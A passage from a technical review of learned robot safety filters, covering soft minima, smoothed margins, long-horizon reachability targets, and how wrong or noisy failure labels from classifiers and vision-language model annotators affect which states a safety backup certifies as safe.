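Dividing the sum by N before taking the logarithm gives an averaged version. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) defines a soft maximum with the same division, and reversing the signs of its inputs and output turns it into a soft minimum. The averaged version lies above the true minimum, again by at most (log N)/κ. The table shows both versions for 100 margins that are all +1, and for 99 margins of +1 and one of −1.

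| Sharpness κ | Log-sum-exp, no failure | Log-sum-exp, one failure | Averaged, no failure | Averaged, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.61 | −3.67 | +1.00 | +0.94 |
| 5 | +0.08 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.08 |
| 50 | +0.91 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.91 |

At κ = 1, the log-sum-exp version is strongly negative even when every margin is +1, so the −3.67 comes almost entirely from the number of inputs. The averaged version dilutes a single false alarm to +0.94, but it does the same to a single real failure. With margins of ±1, it turns negative only when the share of failures exceeds 1/(1 + e^κ), which is 27% at κ = 1 and 0.67% at κ = 5. At κ = 5, a single failure therefore makes the result negative only if there are at most 149 margins.

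The sharpness κ also affects which margins a filter responds to. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) shows that the gradient of the log-sum-exp minimum is a weighted average of its inputs' gradients, with weights proportional to e^(−κz). In the example with one failure, that failure gets 99.6% of the weight at κ = 5 but only 7% at κ = 1. At κ = 1, the filter would have a very low value and little indication of which way to steer.

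Cinun and Hu use a sharp version on a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. Before each command, their filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop. The check covers 120 lidar rays at 20 future moments, giving 2,400 margins, and conditions on the present and the end of the manoeuvre bring the total to 2,760. Enforcing the conditions separately took 30.5 milliseconds per command. Merging them into one cut this to 5.7 milliseconds, and solving the merged condition with a formula instead of a general solver cut it to 2.5.

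With κ = 50 and 2,760 inputs, the merged value can be at most 0.158 below the smallest margin. The margin is zero on an ellipse around the robot, and for an obstacle straight ahead, 0.158 corresponds to about 4.5 cm beyond that ellipse. This error is small enough to accept for faster computation, but merging doesn't protect against false alarms. If a reflection produces one lidar point inside the ellipse, the merged value is negative. Cinun and Hu exclude arbitrary lidar noise from their guarantee.

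### Soft minima inside the backup

These filters apply the soft minimum once, to a list of fixed length. The safety backup takes a new minimum at every step, so the shortfalls add up if each minimum is replaced with a soft one.

In the bag example, the correctly labelled resting state has a margin of +1 and leads only to itself. Without a discount, the log-sum-exp version gives this state the value 1 − log(n + 1)/κ after n updates, which falls without limit as n grows. At κ = 5, the value turns negative after 148 updates, or about ten seconds of looking ahead at 15 frames per second.

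The discounted backup of Fisac and colleagues stops the resting state's value from falling indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, the value settles at about 0.33 for κ = 5 and at −2.4 for κ = 1. Both are below the block simulation's threshold of 0.4, so the state would still be rejected. Raising γ to 0.999 makes even the κ = 5 value slightly negative, so a designer who gradually raises γ during training also has to sharpen the minimum.

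The averaged minimum gives the resting state a value of exactly +1 at every sharpness κ, but it weakens the effect of real failures on the states that lead to them. In a corridor with margins of +1 that ends in a failure of −1, each step back from the failure halves its weight, defined as the excess of e^(−κV) over its value at a safe state. Even without discounting, V stays negative for only 7 steps before the failure at κ = 5 and for 1 step at κ = 1. Seven steps is about as far as an ordinary minimum reaches with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Reaching 72 steps requires κ = 50.

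A designer can also soften the maximum over actions. Suppose one of 20 actions leads to a state with value +1 and the other 19 lead to −1. The corrected soft maximum in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation* gives +0.40 at sharpness κ = 5 and −0.72 at κ = 1. The lower sharpness helps if the +1 comes from a missed failure, because one wrong label can no longer make an unsafe state count as safe. But it also marks a safe state as unsafe if the +1 is correct, for example when that action leads to the only place to set down the bag.

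### Smoother margin functions

A smoother margin function changes ℓ before the backup begins. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues developed one in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, mainly to make filters less abrupt.

Most of the filters described so far switch completely to the safety policy when V falls to a threshold. A *control barrier function* allows gradual correction instead. It limits the fraction of the safety value that the robot may lose in one step, and the filter chooses the action within this limit that is closest to the task controller's proposal. This requires ranking acceptable actions by how safe they are.

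A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels provides little of this information. Its output stays near the top of its range until just before the failure and then drops almost instantly. In a simulated driving example, Nakamura and colleagues computed V on a grid from such a margin, and all the sampled actions had similarly high values. With a smooth margin, about half of the same actions scored as less safe. The difference came from the margin alone, because the grid solver had a perfect model of the car.

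They also prove a bound that links the two functions. Call the largest rate at which a function changes between nearby states its slope. If one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most K, and γK is below 1, then

slope of V ≤ slope of ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γK)}.

The proof compares two nearby states. If the current margin determines the backup, their values differ by no more than their margins do. If the next value determines it, their values differ by at most 1 − γ times the difference in their margins, plus γK times the slope of V times the distance between the states. Solving for the slope gives the second term.

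When nearby states never move apart, K is at most 1 and V is no steeper than ℓ. At γ = 0.995, which Nakamura and colleagues used for training, K has to stay below 1.005, and at K = 1.004 the bound allows V to be up to 4.9 times as steep as ℓ. They acknowledge that contact between objects can make K large and that a learned latent space may not meet the theorem's conditions at all. They treat the theorem as a reason to smooth ℓ, not as a guarantee for the robot.

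Their method, LatentCBF, needs no new labels. It adds two terms to the classifier's training:

- One term pushes the scores of safe images up and those of failure images down.
- The other is a *gradient penalty*. The program picks random points on straight lines between safe and failed latents and penalises the classifier when its slope there differs from a target β, which was 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the real arm.

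A further term, kept from the older method, holds the sign of each score to its label.

In the driving simulation, the penalty cut the largest change in ℓ within one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. False alarms fell from 2.5% to 0.60% of the states encountered, while missed failures rose from 0.63% to 1.0%. The total error rate halved, but the classifier missed about 7% of real failures instead of 5%. These figures come from one task, so the shift towards missed failures may not occur in others.

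The hardware test used the bag of sweets again. The team trained the task controller on both safe and unsafe grasps, then ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, smooth margin (LatentCBF) | 0% | 20% | 80% |

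All three filters prevented every spill in these runs. LatentCBF raised safe task success from 38% to 80% by letting the robot finish the job more often. Neither the gradual filter nor the smooth margin alone produced this gain. The training data also mattered. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version whose V was trained only on the safety policy's actions spilled in 20% of trials.

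### What a slope limit does to a wrong label

Nakamura and colleagues did not test noisy labels, but the effect of a strict slope limit on them follows from its definition. Suppose ℓ can change by at most L per unit of distance in the latent space. If a correctly labelled safe image has margin m, any image within a distance d of it has a margin of at least m − Ld. So a false alarm less than m/L from the safe image can't produce a negative margin, as long as the safe image keeps its margin m.

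The same argument applies to missed failures, with the signs reversed. An image wrongly labelled acceptable can't get a positive margin if it lies close enough to a recognised failure. A slope limit is therefore one form of smoothing that can correct isolated errors in both directions. It corrects them before the backup begins, and an error that no longer changes the sign of ℓ doesn't by itself remove any state from the safe set.

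A slope limit can correct a single wrong label but fail to correct a cluster of them. For example, if images lie one unit apart along a line, with correct margins of +1 and a slope limit of 0.5, the neighbours of a single flipped label keep its margin at +0.5 or higher. With three flipped in a row, the middle margin can fall as low as 0. With five in a row, the middle image is three units from the nearest correct label, so its margin can reach −0.5 and the false alarm can remain. In the same way, five missed failures in a row can make part of the failure region look safe. Errors of this size are easy to produce because a light reflection or a misplaced mark in a recording affects many similar frames.

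The slope limit can also remove rare but real failures. If a single sweet on the table barely changes the latent, the failure image lies close to many safe ones, and the limit raises its margin just as it would for a false alarm.

A classifier could satisfy the limit around a false alarm either by raising the margin of the mislabelled image or by lowering the margins of the correctly labelled images near it. Which happens depends on the training loss, which LatentCBF averages over safe images and failure images separately. If failures make up a seventh of the labels, one failure label counts as much as six safe labels. It then takes more than six near-identical safe images to outweigh a false alarm, but only one correctly labelled failure nearby to outweigh a missed failure. The loss therefore counteracts missed failures more strongly than false alarms, although LatentCBF's error rates in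 the driving simulation changed in the opposite direction.

A penalty only discourages steep slopes, so a confident wrong label can survive if fitting it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it increases the penalty. In the simulation, the gradient penalty had ten times the weight of the term that enforces the labels' signs. On the real arm, it had a tenth of that term's weight, which probably made wrong labels more likely to survive.

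### Errors redrawn at each visit

A trained classifier that mislabels a state makes the same mistake on every visit, even with a softened minimum or a smoother margin. More training data from that state then reproduces the mistake more exactly.

A *redrawn* error is sampled anew at each visit. It can arise when the label is computed on the spot from noisy sensor readings, or when a vision-language model samples a different answer. World models can mix redrawn errors with errors that persist across visits. The world model in Nakamura and colleagues' driving simulation draws part of its latent at random, so two visits to the same scene can fall on different sides of the classifier's boundary.

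Errors that are redrawn at each visit push V down, even though the average margin stays close to the truth. If a safe state gets +1 on 99% of visits and −1 on 1%, its average margin is 0.98. But the network that learns V is trained on a target computed at each visit, and that target already contains a minimum. Training with squared error moves the network towards the average of these targets, and the mean of a minimum is at most the minimum of the means.

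How far they push it can be calculated for the resting state. Let p be the false alarm rate. On a visit with a correct label, the minimum in the discounted backup equals V, and on a visit with a false alarm it equals −1. Averaging gives

V = (1 − γ)(1 − 2p) + γ[(1 − p)V − p].

Solving for V shows that it is negative when p is greater than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

| False alarm rate p | Average margin | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.999 |
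|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 | −0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.82 | −0.005 | −0.82 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.31 | −0.68 | −0.96 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.83 | −0.98 |

At γ = 0.99, a false alarm rate of about 1% is enough to make a safe resting state look unsafe. If γ is the probability that an episode continues at each step, episodes last about 100 steps on average, and a 1% error rate gives a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm before the episode ends. A single false alarm sets the minimum, even if all the other labels are correct.

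The same bias helps with missed failures. In the earlier example of the robot stuck against a glass door, now with redrawn errors and the 43.6% miss rate from the tests by Tabbara and colleagues, a single correct label in the following steps is enough to lower the minimum.

| Situation at γ = 0.99 | Fixed errors | Redrawn errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe resting states, 1% false alarms | −1 for 1% of them, +1 for the rest | −0.005 for all of them |
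| Permanent crash states, 43.6% missed | +1 for 43.6% of them, −1 for the rest | −0.98 for all of them |

Redrawn errors therefore cause a small loss in every safe state, instead of the total loss that fixed errors cause in a few. A brief failure benefits less because the robot passes through it only once. If the robot is safe afterwards, the failure's average value at that miss rate is −0.13, and the negative value extends 11 steps upstream instead of 68.

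The result depends on whether averaging happens before or after the backup. Estimating the average margin at each state before running the backup would give the resting state a value of 0.98. Training a classifier on many labels for similar images has roughly the same effect. It averages out an annotator's random slips, but fixed errors remain where the annotator mislabels similar images in the same way or the classifier can't fit the correct labels.

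Randomness in the dynamics has the same effect as randomness in the labels. If a gust pushes the robot into a real failure on 1% of its steps, the averaged targets are the same as those for 1% false alarms. A low V is then correct, since a robot that faces this risk at every step will eventually fail. But the learner can't distinguish redrawn false alarms from a real recurring risk. Storing a probability of failure instead of a worst margin, as *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does, makes the risk easier to read but doesn't by itself separate false alarms from real failures.

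### Targets that look further ahead

Each target in this calculation covers one step ahead and uses the network's own estimate for everything later. *λ-Reachability*, the humanoid study whose one-step baseline missed about half of the upcoming failures, uses longer stretches of recorded experience instead.

For each recorded state, the program draws a random number of steps n. The chance of drawing n = k is (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), so the average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The target is the worst margin over that stretch, combined with the network's estimate at the end of it:

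target = min{ ℓ(s₀), …, ℓ(sₙ₋₁), V(sₙ) }.

The program includes V(sₙ) only with probability δⁿ, where δ is a second number below 1. Omitting it some of the time makes the update a contraction, so the equation has one solution without an explicit discount. The solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed. This avoids the tradeoff between stability and accuracy in choosing γ.

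The table gives the share of states that the learned V rated as safe although the robot later failed. The last row comes from a network trained directly on the worst margin in the rest of each recorded run.

| Method | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Balls, simulated | Flat ground, real robot | Balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one step | 49% | 60% | 60% | 45% | 72% |
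| λ = 0 | 47% | 60% | 60% | 32% | 54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 32% | 45% | 48% | 19% | 48% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 9% | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6% | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Direct training on outcomes | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 20% | 23% |

In simulation, warnings with λ = 0.99 covered at least 98% of the time available before a failure, compared with about 22% for the one-step baseline. The gain came mainly from using longer stretches, since λ = 0 also looks only one step ahead and performed almost as badly as the baseline.

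The comparison on the real robot is less controlled because the λ-Reachability networks had extra training terms, including one that rewarded the correct sign, and the discounted baseline had none of them. This may explain why λ = 0 clearly beat the baseline on hardware but not in simulation. On flat ground, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99. The paper suggests that noise in the robot's own sensors made the distant future harder to predict there, so a V that relied on nearer events was more robust.

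All of these labels came from formulas. In the simulated balance tasks, the robot was unsafe if its trunk was lower than 0.2 m or tilted more than 45 degrees. The experiments therefore show how well long targets pass correct labels back to earlier states, but not what happens when the labels are wrong.

The exact equation shows how far a fixed error spreads. In a corridor with margins of +1 and a failure label of −1 at the end, setting both λ and δ to 0.99 makes V negative for 166 steps before the label, compared with 68 in the discounted backup at γ = 0.99. The longer negative stretch gives earlier warning of a real failure, but it also means that a false label rules out more of the corridor.

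For redrawn errors, what matters is how many labels each target contains. At λ = 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance that a stretch contains no false alarm is

(1 − λ)(1 − p) / [1 − λ(1 − p)] ≈ 0.4975,

so about half of the targets contain at least one. (The paper capped stretches at 200 steps, which lowers the share to 44%.) At λ = 0.5, only 2% do. Each affected target is −1 however safe the state is.

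If the program never used the network's own estimate, the average target for the resting state would be 0.4975 − 0.5025 = −0.005, the same as in the discounted backup at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.99, the program uses that estimate about a third to a half of the time, and the estimate already includes the effect of later false alarms. Without the cap on stretches, V for the resting state then settles at −0.5, and V turns negative once the false alarm rate passes roughly 0.4%. Longer targets thus make V turn negative at a lower rate of redrawn false alarms, for the same reason that they detect real failures earlier.

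### Errors that the network makes itself

A network can produce a false alarm even if every label is right. *λ-Reachability* warns that networks which start out too pessimistic can reinforce their own errors, because an unsafe estimate at one state becomes part of the target for the states before it. This is the learned counterpart of the all-unsafe solution that Castellano and colleagues found. To counter this, *λ-Reachability* starts with every state marked strongly safe. It also trains two networks and uses the safer of their two estimates in each target, so a false alarm in only one network doesn't spread.

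Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) do the opposite in *Contract2Reach*. They compute one estimate by looking a single step ahead and another by simulating several steps under the learned policy, then train on the lower of the two. They do this because the network may overestimate V and mark an unsafe state as safe. The simulated run can't do better than the best possible policy, so its worst margin is a useful check on an optimistic estimate. But a false alarm in either estimate is enough to lower the target.

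*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also uses one-step targets and simulated runs of random length, but it trains on an even mixture of the two. If the one-step target is +1 and the longer one is −1, the network learns a value near 0, whereas *Contract2Reach* would use −1. The mixture halves the effect of a false alarm that appears in only one of the targets, but also of a real failure that appears only in the longer run.

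None of these choices corrects a fixed error in ℓ. Both networks in *λ-Reachability* learn from the same margins, so a false alarm from the classifier appears in both, and the safer-looking value is still wrong. In *Contract2Reach*, a missed failure raises the margin in both the one-step estimate and the simulated run. In either method, comparing the two estimates can't expose an error that they share.

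## How often failure labels are wrong, and what flipped labels do

The false alarm rate a backup can tolerate ranges from almost zero in a one-way corridor to 50% in a tree with two choices per state. Measured error rates for automatic labels cover that whole range and depend heavily on what the labeller has to recognise.

### Vision-language models as annotators

Tabbara and colleagues built their test from 5,000 simulated recordings of a robot arm moving groceries around a table that also held a wine bottle, a milk carton and a book. The arm's controller was given its task but no information about which of these objects to avoid, and 88.6% of the recordings contain at least one violation. The team drew 250 images in which a protected object had toppled or was touched by the arm or something it was moving, and 250 that showed neither. Each image combined a view of the scene with one from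 the wrist camera. The correct answers came from the simulator's records.

The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formulas for a tree with two actions per state to each model's false alarm rate. Only the last column includes an opponent, who picks one of two outcomes.

| Model | Failures missed | Non-failures flagged | Safe states lost, tree | Safe states lost, tree with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
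| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 43.6% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.2% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.8% | 22.4% | 28.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 25.2% | 33.7% | 100% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 14.4% | 64.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 90.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B, Cosmos v2-8b, Cosmos v3 Super, Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.4–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

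The models in the bottom row lose no safe states because they labeled nearly every image acceptable. Two of them labeled all 500 images acceptable and still scored 50% overall, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide here. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures, but it flagged so many acceptable images that even the tree without an opponent would have no safe states left.

The tree with an opponent collapses at a false alarm rate of 8.1%, which is between the measured rates of Gemini (12 wrong images) and GPT-5.5 (22). With a sample of 250, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, so the test is too small to show which side of the threshold it is on. In a discounted corridor with margins of ±1, Gemini's measured rate of 4.8% would remove 29% of the safe states at γ = 0.9 and 97% at γ = 0.99.

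The miss rates are further from tolerable. If every route from a doomed state ends in a brief failure and each state has two actions, Gemini's 43.6% miss rate leads to a 68% chance of wrongly certifying a state as safe one step upstream and a 90% chance two steps upstream. With an opponent, the chance instead falls to 34% one step upstream and 22% two steps upstream. Seven of the eleven models miss more than 62% of failures, and for them the chance would grow with each step upstream even with an opponent.

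In practice, false alarms also make up a larger share of flagged frames than the balanced test suggests. If 1% of the frames in a recording show a failure, about 89% of the frames Gemini flags would be false alarms at its rates in the test. Some of the test's false alarms may have come from the prompt, which told the models to count a visibly displaced object as a failure, while the simulator's labels counted only contact and toppling.

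These comparisons are rough because the formulas assume independent errors, which is unlikely to hold for a model's errors on similar images. Gemini correctly named the object closest to the gripper in 73% of images, and no other model exceeded about 52%. A model that mistakes which object the gripper is near will probably misjudge every frame of the approach to that object. The open models ran with randomness switched off, so their errors are fixed for a given image. The commercial models ran at default settings, so some of their errors may change if they are run again on the same image.

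A second test weakly suggests that extra frames do little to make up for poor accuracy on single images. Tabbara and colleagues showed the models 276 windows of ten consecutive frames, about one second of video each, and asked whether any frame contained a violation. Gemini missed 62.4% of the windows that contained one. If all ten frames had shown the violation and Gemini had judged each independently at its single-image rate, it would have missed only 0.02%. The two tests aren't equivalent, since a window may contain just one frame with a violation and the model answers once for all ten.

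Stronger general models have appeared since this test, so the rates apply only to the eleven models tested and don't show how well the approach could work. The test also didn't run the models' labels through the backup. Tabbara and colleagues judged the models too unreliable to supply margins and trained their own filters on distances from the simulator. Even with those margins and exact object positions, their language-conditioned filter reduced collisions only from 76% to 46% of runs in a grasping task, so correct labels alone don't make a good filter.

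### What a second network learns from the answers

A latent safety filter usually gets its margins from a classifier trained on the labels, and this training may average out some of the errors. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured accuracy before and after such training. They had the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B answer yes-or-no questions about images, trained a small network on its answers, and checked the outputs of both models against the simulator. The images came from GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes, and from a robot scene with a lockable drawer, a lockable window and a cube.

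| Question | Vision-language model correct | Trained network correct |
|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all questions | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Is the drawer unlocked? | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Is the window unlocked? | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Is the cube in the drawer? | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Is the drawer open? | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Is the window fully open? | 59.0% | 58.3% |

The same model in the same scene was almost perfect on the locks, which change colour, but poor at detecting whether a panel had moved. The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time, which is more accurate than both.

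In GeoGrid, the second network removed nearly all the errors. The grid has ten fixed layouts and 64 cells for the agent to stand in, which makes at most 640 different pictures. Each picture therefore appears about 73 times on average in the 46,890 recorded moves, so the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. In the robot scene, training helped with the drawer: the reported precision and recall imply that the share of closed drawers called open fell from 33% to 25%. For the window, the network learned to repeat the mistake, and the share of open windows missed rose slightly, from 59.7% to 62.4%.

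These errors also come in runs. In the robot scene, Parac and Ardon ran Gemma on only every tenth frame and interpolated the labels in between, so one wrong answer can make the labels of nearby frames wrong too.

### Failures that the images don't show

For some constraints, even a perfect annotator would make mistakes if the only evidence were the camera image. Kim and colleagues put a number on this for their pan of wax with its infrared labels. They asked how much of the uncertainty about the label an image removes. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about label Y beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing image X, the share removed is

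[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y).

They estimated a lower bound on this share by training a simple classifier on each camera's encoded images. The estimate was 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, at 87.0% for the ordinary camera and 96.9% for the infrared one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of safe images passed, was 62.6% and 98.3%, respectively. If about a tenth of the images were failures, as in the study's prediction test, the ordinary-camera classifier caught about a third of them.

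The same study includes a simulation that closely resembles the glass-door case, in which a robot rests in a failure that the classifier doesn't recognise. A vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. The infrared image shows the vehicle's temperature throughout, but the ordinary image shows scorching only after it has left the plate, so an overheated vehicle still on the plate looks like a cool one. Kim and colleagues trained a filter with the safety backup on each kind of data.

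With infrared, the vehicle accelerated off the plate. With ordinary images alone, it stopped on the plate and overheated without showing any visible sign of failure. Both kinds of error favour stopping, because staying looks safe to a classifier that can't detect heat, and leaving may reveal a scorched vehicle. In a separate test, the ordinary-image classifier missed only about 5% of failures on average and flagged 14% of safe states, but the policy kept the vehicle in exactly the states where the misses were concentrated.

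On the real hotplate, the filter with only the ordinary camera usually failed to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that also received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared images as well. It was no better at recognising overheating, since its images removed only 15% of the uncertainty, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The extra training seems to have taught the model how lifting changes the temperature, even though it couldn't tell what the temperature was at any given moment. This filter stepped in earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras, at an average infrared brightness of 0.52 instead of 0.70 (0.75 counts as overheated).

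In the rice-pouring task, the camera can see a spill but can't see into the bottle. The controller predicts a short stretch ahead instead of using the safety backup, and stops the pour if the chance of a spill exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold from 50 recorded spills so that about 12% of spills would get through. This gave a threshold of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with a touch sensor. Both then let 14% of full bottles spill. With empty bottles, which can't spill, the touch model allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only model 18%. With these thresholds, being unable to see into the bottle caused many more false alarms but no extra spills.

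### Labels flipped on purpose

Flipping labels on purpose separates the effect of wrong labels from that of other faults in a filter. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) does this with labels that each cover a whole stretch of behaviour. An annotator marks only whether a run has broken an unknown limit by a certain point, and the program has to infer which steps caused the violation.

The method estimates the probability that the limit is still intact after each step and writes it as a product with one factor per step. Suppose the estimate is 0.95 after step 20, 0.90 after step 21 and 0.18 after step 22. The factor for step 22 is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2, which gives that step a cost of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The cost of step 21 is only about 0.05. A step that appears just as often in accepted runs gets a factor near 1 and a cost near 0. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning then keeps the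 average total cost below a fixed budget, so the method adds up costs and has no minimum-based backup.

No factor can exceed 1, because a broken limit stays broken, and this gives some protection against flipped labels. If a limit is labeled "broken" at step 20 and "intact" at step 40, no set of factors can fit both labels. If these two labels are the only data, the best fit is a probability of one half at both steps. Otherwise, the other runs determine which label the fit favors.

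In the flip experiment, Low and colleagues gave the program 1,000 labelled runs and reversed each label with a fixed probability, in either direction. The table shows the average true cost of the resulting behaviour for four simulated robots, and the standard deviation across training runs at flip probabilities of 0% and 20%. The hidden cost limit was 25.

| Task | Cost, no flips | Cost, 5% | Cost, 10% | Cost, 20% | Deviation, no flips | Deviation, 20% | Change in reward at 20% |
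|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 4.7 | 18.9 | −7% |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 4.7 | 55.2 | −8% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 15.0 | −37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 35.7 | −19% |

Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, and three of the four tasks stay within the limit at 10% noise. Hopper exceeds it at 5%, and at 20% its cost is almost twice the limit. The spread may matter more than the averages. In CarRun, the standard deviation grew from 4.8 to 35.7, so some training runs must have been far worse than the average suggests. Low and colleagues argue that noise makes the method more cautious, which fits CarRun and AntRun up to 10% but doesn't fit Hopper at any noise level.

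Annotators can also compare runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) learns a cost from judgements about which of two runs is safer, together with a safe-or-unsafe label for each run. This method also limits the average total cost per run, and it can go wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 10 each and a tenth has a cost of 200 because one collision led to several more. The average is 29, above a limit of 25. A model that ranks all ten runs correctly but estimates the last one's cost as 40 gets an average of 13, so the behaviour is wrongly classed as safe.

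To counter this, Li and colleagues train the model to score unsafe runs above a positive number δ and not merely above zero. They call the gap a dead zone, and it changes how many flips the method can absorb. Take many similar runs that are all safe, of which a share p carry the label "unsafe", and consider only the part of the training loss that uses these labels. The learned cost ends up on the unsafe side when

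p > 1 / (1 + 2σ(δ)), where σ(δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−δ)).

Without a dead zone, the threshold is 50%. With δ = 2 it is 36%, and it can't fall below a third. For runs that are actually unsafe, the tolerable share of wrong "safe" labels rises from 50% to 64%. The dead zone therefore lowers the tolerance for false alarms and raises it for missed failures, which is usually the right tradeoff for a safety constraint.

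We can learn more about the safety backup from Parac and Ardon's flipped labels, although their method also adds up rewards. It tracks progress through a task with a *reward machine*, a small flowchart that changes state when certain labels appear. In the GeoGrid task called Logic, the agent must visit six objects in a set order of colours. In the Safety task, it must visit three colours in order and avoid triangles. A single wrong label can move the flowchart forward or end the episode, and later correct labels don't move it back. A wrong label in the safety backup is just as persistent, but its effect spreads to earlier states instead of later ones.

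Parac and Ardon compared a naive tracker, which treats every label as correct, with one that keeps a probability for each state of the flowchart. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Task and tracker | No added flips | 2% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, naive | 99% | 55% |
| Logic, with probabilities | 98% | 79% |
| Safety, naive | 95% | 70% |
| Safety, with probabilities | 95% | 85% |

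The recorded episodes average 47 steps. With a 2% error rate per step, if one flipped label were enough to make the flowchart fail, it would fail in 61% of episodes.

The second tracker does better because it takes the labeller's error rates into account. If the agent is on a red object 5% of the time and 2% of labels are flipped, a report of "red" is correct with probability

0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%,

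so the tracker shifts only part of its belief. It also uses facts about the scene, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Those facts were essential in the robot scene. With Gemma's own errors and no added flips, the naive tracker opened the drawer and window in 59% of runs, a tracker with probabilities but without the facts in 49%, and the full version in 98%, the same as with perfect labels. In a task that required closing and locking both, the full version reached only 53%, against 97% with perfect labels. That task depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, where Gemma was least reliable.

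None of these three methods takes a minimum over time, so their tolerances don't carry over directly to the safety backup. The flips in *TraCeS* and GeoGrid are also random, so repeated examples can average them out. The closed window is a better guide to what a systematic error does.

### A backup with heavier failure labels

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the discounted safety backup of Fisac and colleagues. Their method, FOCAL, learns from a fixed set of recordings without further trials. It converts each state's cost label into a margin of +1 for an acceptable state or −25 for a failure. With benchmark labels, FOCAL met the cost limit on every task they evaluated.

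With a discount, the larger failure margin lets each failure label affect states much farther away. At γ = 0.99, the corridor formula gives a reach of 324 steps, compared with 68 for a failure margin of −1. The longer reach helps when the failure is real. But if 1% of the states in a corridor are falsely labeled as failures, it raises the share of safe states lost from 50% to 96%.

Redrawn errors become harder to tolerate as well. For a safe resting state with a false alarm rate of p, averaging the targets as before makes the value negative when

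p > (1 − γ)/(26 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, that is 0.04%, or one visit in 2,500, compared with about 1% for margins of ±1. Of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested, only four could meet that limit. Those four flagged no acceptable images, but they missed at least 98% of failures.

Learning from recordings can also hide actions that would avoid a false alarm. FOCAL estimates the best next value from the actions in the data, so that it doesn't rely on guesses about untried actions. If the recordings show the robot in s₂ lowering the bag onto the table but never onto the tray, a false alarm on the table can make s₂ look unsafe even though the tray was available. The network may generalise from similar states, but the training target doesn't require it to.

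FOCAL trains two networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the more pessimistic estimate, so a false alarm in only one of them still counts. It also leaves some contradictory examples out of the policy's training, such as a state rated doomed whose recorded action is rated safe. Leaving these out can catch mistakes that the networks make in learning, but it doesn't reliably catch a wrong label in the margins they share.

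A false alarm then changes what the policy is trained to do, because training pushes it towards higher reward where the estimated value is positive and towards smaller violations where the value is negative. Even a false alarm too far away to change the sign has some effect. When Keswani and colleagues run the policy, they scale the variety of candidate actions by the estimated value, up to a maximum of 1. If a distant false alarm lowers a safe state's value from 1 to 0.4, the state still counts as safe, but the policy draws its candidates from a range 40% as wide.

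## Remedies for noisy and ambiguous labels

Wrong labels are simplest to fix in the data, before the classifier learns them. Most such fixes reduce either false alarms or missed failures but increase the other. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume independent errors and use the error rates of the best overall labeller in the tests by Tabbara and colleagues, which flagged 4.8% of acceptable images and missed 43.6% of failures.

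### Rules that use neighbouring frames

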